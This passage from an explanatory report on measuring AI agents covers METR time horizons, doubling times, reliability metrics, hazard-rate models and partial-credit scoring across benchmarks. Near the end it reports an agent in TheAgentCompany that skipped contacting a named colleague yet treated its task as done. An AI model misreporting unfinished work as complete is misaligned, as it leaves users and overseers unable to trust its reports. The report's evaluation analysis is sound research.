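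All of these values lie inside the published interval, as METR points out. But they are also all below the published estimate, so 12 hours looks generous. However, METR leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them raised horizons in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether the true figure for Opus 4.6 is nearer six hours or 15.

METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives only a lower limit for the model's horizon, 16 hours. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours with which to find an upper limit.

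### Doubling times and the starting year

To measure the pace of progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for models released since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time for 80% horizons, which are several times shorter, was almost the same, at 204 days.

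The answer depends heavily on where the line starts. METR gave these doubling times in January 2026, in days:

| Models released since | Original tasks | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 (no interval) |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 (no interval) | 89 (no interval) |

METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the larger collection, so the line from 2019 in the right-hand column uses those models' old horizons.

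Time horizons that double every 196 days, the rate since 2019, grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The yearly factor is seven at the rate since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, and 17 at the rate since 2024, a doubling every 89 days. Kwa and colleagues used a month of work, 167 hours, as a milestone. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, so that milestone is about five doublings away. Reaching it would take 32 months at the rate since 2019, 21 months at the rate since 2023 and less than 15 months at the rate since 2024.

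Trend lines that start in later years describe current models better, but they are fitted to fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025, so they put little confidence in the faster trend. A line starting in 2023 seems a reasonable compromise. It leaves out the three oldest models, which METR could test only on the original tasks, and its interval is still fairly narrow.

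All the figures in the table predate the March correction. The old code overestimated the horizons of strong models and underestimated those of weak ones, so it made progress look slightly too fast. Cutting the longest horizons by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, out of the six and a half doublings between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

### How good the case for an exponential is

A straight line on a logarithmic chart means exponential growth, in which the horizon multiplies by the same factor each year. Using AI models released up to March 2025, METR compared exponential growth with linear growth, which adds the same number of minutes each year, and hyperbolic growth, which speeds up until the horizon reaches infinity on a particular date. The exponential curve fitted much better than either.

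METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

It is more doubtful that horizons have grown at a single rate since 2019. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was already above the long-run trend, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). According to METR's January note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced about 2.4-fold growth. When METR re-estimated the recent models on its larger collection, the full series since 2019 also fitted a straight line slightly less well than before.

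These results are consistent with either a change of pace around 2024 or growth that keeps accelerating. The larger collection includes only 11 models that led the field when they came out, which is probably too few to tell the two apart. Kwa and colleagues mention that the trend could speed up if AI systems help to develop their successors, or slow down if there are limits on the growth of computing power.

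Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they question what a doubling means. In their analysis, raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, on a scale with no natural unit. After rescaling, these ability scores nearly matched METR's horizons, and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. The straight line on METR's chart may therefore show steady growth in general ability on these tasks, with hours and minutes as approximate labels.

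### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their November 2026 update that the capabilities in question "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. It describes METR's earlier trend as a doubling every four months, which is close to the 131-day doubling time since 2023 and much faster than the seven months in the original paper.

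Others have tried to get past the ceiling by extrapolation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd took scores from Anthropic's internal index of model capability and converted them to time horizons using the past relationship between such scores and horizons. He concluded that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, about a working week. The estimate fits METR's trend but can't independently confirm it, because Todd assumed that the relationship between scores and horizons continues beyond the tasks used to establish it.

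Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same pattern as shorter ones. Difficulty might level off somewhere above 30 hours, as it does between two and 30 minutes, and a modest improvement in the models would then raise horizons sharply. If difficulty instead rose more steeply, horizons would seem to stall even as the models kept improving.

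## What a 50% success rate says about reliability

An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half its attempts at two-hour tasks. It might have a 50% chance of solving each such task, or it might always solve half of them and always fail the rest. In the first case, it makes sense to run the agent again after a failure. In the second, running it again won't help, but the user can learn which tasks it solves and rely on it for those.

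### Variation between tasks and within them

GPT-5 falls between these extremes. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's time horizon on the original collection. The model succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, on no run for another third, and on some runs for the rest.

The variance of pass-or-fail results splits into two parts that correspond to the two extremes. If pᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i and p̄ is its average over all tasks, then

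p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The term with (pᵢ − p̄)² measures variation between tasks, and the other term measures variation between runs of the same task. When the average success rate is 50%, the total variance is 0.25. If the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, all of that variance is between runs. It is all between tasks if the agent always solves the same half of them and never solves the rest. If GPT-5 solved its "sometimes" tasks half the time, 0.17 of its variance would be between tasks and 0.08 between runs, so differences between tasks would account for about twice as much variance as chance differences between runs.

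*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar split for an agent built on a Claude Sonnet model, which attempted 87 tasks five times each. About 78% of the variance in its scores came from differences between tasks. Even so, the agent passed only 12 tasks on all five runs, out of 24 that it passed at least once. An evaluator who ran each task once would have credited some of the other 12 and missed the rest, and could not have told them apart from the tasks with consistent results.

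### Success on at least one run and on every run

Comparing pass@k (at least one success in k runs) with pass^k (success on all k runs) shows this difference. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to 2021 work on code generation by Chen and colleagues, and pass^k to τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024.

Evaluators don't know an agent's true success rate on a task, so they estimate both quantities from n runs, of which c succeeded. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the estimator for pass@k, and *AgentWorld* (2026) the one for pass^k:

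pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formulas give the share of all possible groups of k runs that have at least one success, and the share that have only successes. The evaluator then averages the results over all tasks.

Three agents that each succeed on half their runs can get very different scores when k is 8.

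| Agent | Single run | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always solves a third, never solves a third, solves a third half the time | 50% | 67% | 33% |

The last row roughly matches GPT-5's pattern. Eight attempts at each task would raise its success rate from a half to two-thirds, if someone could recognise a successful attempt.

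The estimator is correct on average over many tasks or many repetitions, but with few runs its estimate for a single task can be far off. *AgentWorld* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on eight of ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

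Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Merlet Echavarría applied pass^4 to METR's own runs. Averaged over models, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the difference would be much larger, because each run would need an 84% chance of success, and by Metavert's figures even the 80% horizons of recent models are four to ten times shorter than their 50% horizons. Much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore comes from tasks that an agent reliably fails, not from erratic behaviour on tasks it can do.

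### A half-life for AI agents

Reliability also depends on the length of the task. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a reason why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this into a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this chance is called the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate makes success decay with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon T is the half-life. The chance of success on a task of length t is

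p = 2^(−t/T),

so doubling the length squares the chance of success. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = T × ln p / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The 99.9% horizon is a tenth of the 99% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every 131 days, the faster rate seen since 2023, the delay is a little over two years.

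Ord suggests this happens because a long task consists of many steps, failing any one of them ruins the whole attempt, and agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Small improvements on single steps then let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. An evaluator who looked only at single steps would see a gain of less than one percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) study long execution directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a synthetic task to test both standard models and models that reason before they answer.

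When Ord proposed the model, it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's logistic curve did, with one parameter fewer. It predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's estimate of 15. The two curves disagree much more about Claude Opus 4.5. In METR's original fit for Opus 4.5, each halving of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, so raising the success rate from 50% to 99% takes more than 11 halvings. The table compares that fit with Ord's model and with the values Metavert lists from METR's data file for the larger collection. METR does not publish 99% horizons, so those in the last column are extrapolated from each curve.

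| Curve for Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve, December 2025 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve, larger collection | 294 minutes | 49 minutes | 46 seconds |

The two logistic curves have almost the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of nearly seven. The 99% horizon depends mostly on the shape of the curve, which a slightly different set of tasks can change.

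### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on:

p = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls with time, and if k is above 1, it rises. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for METR's human testers. Of two agents with the same horizon, the one with the lower k does better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones.

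| Value of k | Success on a task a tenth as long as the horizon | Success on a task four times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard rate) | 93% | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 84% | 20% |
| 0.37 (human testers) | 74% | 31% |

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted the data almost as well as METR's logistic curve. But according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve on theoretical grounds, but concludes that nobody knows which is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

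A curve of this kind can fall even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent's hazard rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the others. It would succeed on 56% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. With a single constant rate, success on four-hour tasks would be 56% squared, or 31%. The hazard rate seems to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved more generally that a logistic or Weibull horizon curve, however precisely measured, can never rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task.

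Repeated runs can help separate the explanations. An agent that succeeds on two runs of the same task has faced the task's risk of failure twice. If the hazard rate is constant, succeeding twice is as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. If the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, the second half of a double-length task adds less risk than the first, so a single task must be more than twice as long to be equally hard. If the rate rises, the equally hard task is less than twice as long.

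Zhao applied this test to METR's runs and found no model for which the data clearly pointed to a falling hazard rate. The results for the five strongest models on the original tasks all pointed to a rising rate. The larger collection showed the same pattern, but it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people on. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, which METR's data can't confirm. A rising rate might mean only that difficulty for AI systems grows faster than human working time. The analysis is a single-author preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that hazard rates fall within tasks, but it is weak evidence that they rise.

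### The dispute over the 50% threshold

In May 2026, METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview alarmed many commentators. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that they were panicking over a low bar. He argues that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI, and that a chart based on only 50% success doesn't address it. He also points out that Mythos had exhausted METR's tasks only at that threshold. At 80% or 95%, the tasks were still hard enough to show its limits.

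Metavert's figures support him on this last point. The early version of Mythos had a 50% horizon of about 17 hours, with an interval reaching 55 hours, far beyond METR's longest task. Its 80% horizon was about three hours, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.7. The choice of threshold can also change which model leads. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, against 6.4 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its 80% horizon was shorter, at 70 minutes against 90. (The intervals overlap so much that either order could be wrong.)

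METR uses 50% mainly because it can estimate that horizon most reliably. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon for several reasons. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the 228 in its whole collection. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If bugs made 2% of tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

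These are good reasons not to publish a number, but they don't answer Marcus's objection. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. But METR also notes that both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, which weakens this argument because the 80% figure is not a fully independent measurement.

Even the 80% horizons may be too long. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) allowed tasks of the same length to vary in difficulty and concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. That correction depends heavily on Moss's statistical model. METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, which should already capture part of the variation. The reasonable curves that METR tried for Opus 4.6 also gave 80% horizons within a factor of two of each other.

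The value of a 50% success rate depends on how long the agent's work takes to check. Suppose that a task takes a person two hours and that checking the agent's attempt takes 15 minutes. The person still has to do the task in the half of cases where the agent fails, so the average time is 75 minutes, a saving of 45. If checking takes an hour, the saving is zero. METR accepts in its note that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. For such work, the 50% horizon is very little help in judging whether an agent is ready.

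### Measuring consistency directly

Evaluators can also measure consistency without fitting a curve. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They used 26 airline tasks from the second, τ-bench, and left out 24 that contained errors. They turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice for models that allowed it, so any differences between those models' runs had other causes, such as rounding on busy servers.

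Their score for outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2pᵢ − 1)²,

where pᵢ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task on which every run has the same result scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Over the 24 months, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although the models had become much more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this may be because larger models know more ways to approach a task. The formula may also contribute, since a model that fails a task on all five runs gets a perfect consistency score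 for it. Consistency therefore needs to be read alongside the success rate.

Repeating identical runs also doesn't test whether an agent gives consistent results when users word the same request differently. Most models still performed well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail or changed the format of data, but many gave different results when an instruction was reworded. An agent that passes a task five times out of five may still fail when a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

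*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves, so that an agent gets no credit for failing consistently. It judges a change to an agent by comparing the number of tasks that become consistently solved with the number that stop being consistently solved. This distinguishes a gain in reliability from a higher average caused by a few more lucky runs.

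*DMAIC-Bench*, which tests whether agents make the right decisions in multi-stage data analysis, shows both kinds of failure. On its "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the same score for pass^3 as for pass@3, so it got each task either right on all three attempts or wrong on all three. On its "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents did not get any task right on all three attempts. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so extra attempts would have helped little.

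## Partial credit for unfinished tasks

Every measure described so far counts a run as a success or a failure, which discards a lot of information when tasks are long. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the example of two agents that both score zero on a two-hour task, although one completes eight of ten subtasks and the other completes one. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to give partial credit, meaning a score above zero for an incomplete attempt. The evaluator then has to decide how much each part of the task is worth, and different choices can reverse the ranking of the same two agents.

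### Counting milestones

The simplest method is to divide the task into milestones, which are intermediate results that a grader can check. An agent that reaches m of n milestones scores

S = m / n.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the steps a model completes in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

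Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts it finished. Those attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six attempts out of ten, and GPT-5.5 three out of ten.

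Knowing where an agent stopped also helps explain a failure. The earlier version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. But it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so AISI warns that the result doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Steps in a network attack mostly have to happen in order, but in office work an agent can often do a later part without having done an earlier one properly. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on websites, deals with this by listing prerequisites, so that if a criterion fails, every criterion that depends on it fails too. An agent that writes a good summary of the wrong document could also lose the credit for the summary.

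Evaluators counted milestones well before these benchmarks. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) mentions AgentBoard, which added hand-written subgoals to the usual success rate, and WebCanvas, which scored the key states an agent reached while using a website.

### Weighted rubrics

Some parts of a task matter more than others, so an evaluator may prefer a rubric in which each criterion has a weight. If criterion i has weight wᵢ and score sᵢ, the total is

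S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to score attempts at replicating 20 machine learning papers. The agent has to write all the code without looking at the original. Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric, with the whole replication at the top and the paper's main contributions as the first branches. These keep dividing until each end point, or leaf, is a requirement that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total.

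A leaf scores 0 or 1, and every point above it gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights of 3 and 1. An agent that scores 50% on the first and 100% on the second gets (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%. The weights reflect how important each contribution is to the paper, not how hard it is to reproduce, so two agents with the same score may have done very different amounts of work.

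Some leaves check whether the agent's results match those in the paper. These would be enough on their own, since an agent that reproduces all the results has replicated the paper. Starace and colleagues added leaves that check whether the code ran and whether it appears correct, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

The best agent in April 2025, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. These models are long out of date, but their scores illustrate how rubric results can be misread. The best agent could have earned its 21% without fully replicating any paper, so the score doesn't mean that it replicated one paper in five.

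With a weighted average, an agent can also fail the most important requirement and still score well. Mind2Web 2, a benchmark for web research, prevents this by marking some criteria as critical. If a critical criterion scores zero, so does its whole branch. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, doesn't use this rule because the rule often gives no credit for real progress. In one case, an agent added a missing circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place and didn't update the rest of the diagram. PPT-Eval gives the attempt some credit for the circle, while Mind2Web 2's rule would give it zero.

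### A bonus for finishing

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, wanted to give partial credit while keeping a strong incentive to finish. Their benchmark has 175 tasks in a simulated software company, where agents use internal websites and send messages to colleagues played by a language model. Each task has several checkpoints worth a number of points. The score for an attempt is

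S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns nine points out of ten therefore scores 0.45, and earning the tenth would raise its score to 1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% under this formula. We can calculate from those figures that it earned about 48% of the points on an average task, and about a quarter of the points on the tasks it didn't finish.

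The combined score is hard to interpret without the completion rate. An agent that scores 0.45 may have earned 90% of the points on every task without finishing any, or it may have finished 45% of the tasks and earned nothing on the rest.

### Counting the help an agent needs

Evaluators can also let a person step in when the agent gets stuck, and measure how much help it needs to finish. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) defines a task completion rate (TCR) that allows at most k human interventions per task:

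TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k interventions / all tasks.

The interventions in that work are approvals for actions that might break a security policy, but the formula applies equally well to hints or corrections. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without any interventions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes first running the agent without user involvement, then finding out how much involvement it needs to succeed. The user, who could be another AI agent, keeps a log of what they contributed. *AgencyBench* (2026) instead counts rounds of feedback. A task passes if the agent's work earns at least 60% of the marks within k rounds, so a task can pass without being finished.

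A cruder option is to rate how much help the agent got after each attempt is over. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), a language model rates each attempt from 1 (the agent did not complete the task) to 5 (the agent completed it autonomously). Asking for information the agent could not have known does not lower the rating.

An employer may find the amount of help an agent needs more useful than the share of milestones it reaches, because the amount of help is closer to what using the agent would cost. But counting interventions gives a one-word hint the same weight as an hour of repairs. The result also depends on the helper, since an expert may rescue an attempt that a novice would have to abandon. To compare agents fairly, an evaluator has to set rules for what helpers may do, and preferably record how long they spend helping.

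### Two agents under different rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. A task has ten steps and takes a person ten hours. The first nine steps take four hours in total, including 24 minutes for the first, and the last step takes six hours. Agent A always completes nine steps and then fails. Agent B finishes the task in 40% of its runs and stops after the first step in the other 60%.

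B's average share of milestones is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. On average, B covers 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 4.24 hours of human time.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary score | 0 | 0.40 |
| Share of milestones | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Half for progress, half for finishing | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Human time covered | 4.0 hours | 4.24 hours |

A looks almost twice as good as B when milestones count equally, but useless when only completion counts. The half-and-half formula puts A slightly ahead, but B would lead if the bonus for finishing made up more than about 52% of the score. Weighting the steps can also change the ranking. If the first nine steps have equal weights, B overtakes A once the last step carries more than 57% of the total.

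Which agent is better depends on what happens after it stops. If a colleague takes over unfinished work, A always leaves six hours of it, while B leaves either nothing or more than nine and a half hours. On average, B leaves about 14 minutes less work than A. If nobody can take over, A is useless. B can also be run again after a failure, and three independent runs would give it a 78% chance of finishing at least once. Running A again would never help.

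The comparison changes again if an expert can help with the last step. If a single hint is enough to get A through that step, A's TCR@1 is 100%, although its TCR@0 is zero. B's TCR@0 is 40%, and its TCR@1 depends on whether one hint after the first step would let it finish the task.

### Why completion rates can jump

Binary scoring gives A zero even though it is one step from the end. For the same reason, the small gains on single steps that Ord describes can look like a sudden breakthrough. Suppose that a task has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated attack does, and that an agent has the same independent chance p of completing each step. If the attempt ends at the first failure, then

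chance of finishing = p³²

average steps completed = p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p).

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 80% to 90% more than doubles the number of steps it completes. An evaluator who makes ten attempts and counts only completed tasks would probably miss this improvement, because even at 90% there is about a 70% chance that all ten fail. Going from 90% to 99% is a slightly smaller gain in percentage points, but it raises the task completion rate from 3% to 72%.

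Real steps depend on each other and vary in difficulty. In this model, an agent that averages 16 steps would finish about one attempt in five, but Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and finished none of its ten attempts. That could be bad luck, since the chance of no finishes in ten attempts is about 9% under the model, or the later steps of the attack could be harder than the early ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), applied similar arithmetic to an older dispute about language models. Researchers had described "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent from small models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Addition and multiplication were prominent examples. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model has a chance p of getting each digit of an L-digit answer right,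 its chance of getting the whole answer right is roughly p^L. The expected number of wrong digits is roughly L(1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same answers from GPT-3 family models in two ways. As the models got larger, performance jumped when only fully correct answers counted, but improved gradually when answers were scored by how many changes they needed. The paper also generated more test questions and found that even the smaller models sometimes got the whole answer right, more often than chance would explain, which earlier tests had been too small to detect.

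The same pattern appeared in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. One requires the answer to match the target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

Jason Wei, who helped define emergent abilities, defended the original findings. He argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, Quanta Magazine reports. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he also stresses that researchers can't easily predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

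Other researchers found jumps that remain under gentler scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and tracked their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On the general knowledge test MMLU, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold remained when the researchers instead scored models by the probability they gave to the correct option, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

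*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models that had learned addition from different random starting points fell into two clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore seem right that a jump in completion rates is weak evidence of a jump in the underlying skill, but they haven't shown that skills always improve smoothly. Wei's point also applies to network attacks, since an attacker who stops at step 16 has not taken over the network. Someone monitoring such risks has good reason to track both completions and partial progress. Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through AISI's simulated attack when no model had completed it, so tracking completions alone would have given no warning.

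### Progress and completion on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, gives both a binary and a partial score for each of 108 computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It must follow the company's instructions, find the right amounts in the receipts, compare them with bank and email records, and respond to a message that arrives while it is working. It must also notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it before submitting.

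A grader checks the final state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average, whatever order the agent worked in. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses this benchmark, gives formulas for the two scores. If sᵢ is the score on task i, between 0 and 1, and N is the number of tasks, then

Partial = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N.

The table shows the results for three models that could take several actions at once, with a limit of 500 steps per task.

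| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,000 |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on the partial score but well behind on the binary one. The two models resemble agents A and B, though the contrast between them is smaller. GPT-5.5 usually makes some progress on a task, while Opus 4.7 more often gets either full credit or none. In an analysis of one run per model, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%.

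Using more computation also affects the two scores differently. Opus 4.8 produces about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5. Its partial score is only about 10% higher, but it completes over 50% more tasks. None of the models in the comparison finished any of the longest tasks, which take people more than 163 minutes, although their partial scores on these tasks stayed high.

The scores also show that checkpoints within a task tend to pass or fail together. Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of the tasks. If it had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would almost never pass them all.

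A binary score for one system isn't comparable to a partial score for another. Opus 4.8's partial score is more than two and a half times its binary score for the same runs. A company that published only its partial score could seem far ahead of a competitor that published only its binary score, even if their agents were identical.

Scores also have to cover the same set of tasks to be comparable. *RSIAgent* reports results on only the 82 of 108 tasks that work offline, and counts one task as a zero because its set-up failed.

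Even when both scores are available, small differences between models may not mean much. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a binary score of 21.2% and a partial score of 53.3% for Qwen-CUA-Max, which is above Opus 4.8 on the binary score and below it on the partial score. The gap in the binary score is less than one task out of 108, which is too small to show that either model is better at finishing tasks.

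### Earning points without approaching the goal

Early milestones are often much easier than later ones. One software task in *TheAgentCompany* has checkpoints for downloading a project's code, building the program and starting a server. Downloading the code can take a single command. An agent that can do only the first part of many tasks may earn a fair number of points without ever producing anything useful.

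Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of their benchmark that checks only whether the agent's code looks correct, without running it. They found that o1's scores on this version correlated only weakly with its scores on the full benchmark (0.48). Credit for plausible code is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results.

Nearly all of a task's value may also depend on the last step. An employee who fills out an expense claim but never submits it gets no money back. In *TheAgentCompany*, one agent correctly asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. The colleague told it to talk to Chen Xinyi, but the agent never contacted her and treated the task as done. A checkpoint for asking the right question would still give this attempt partial credit.

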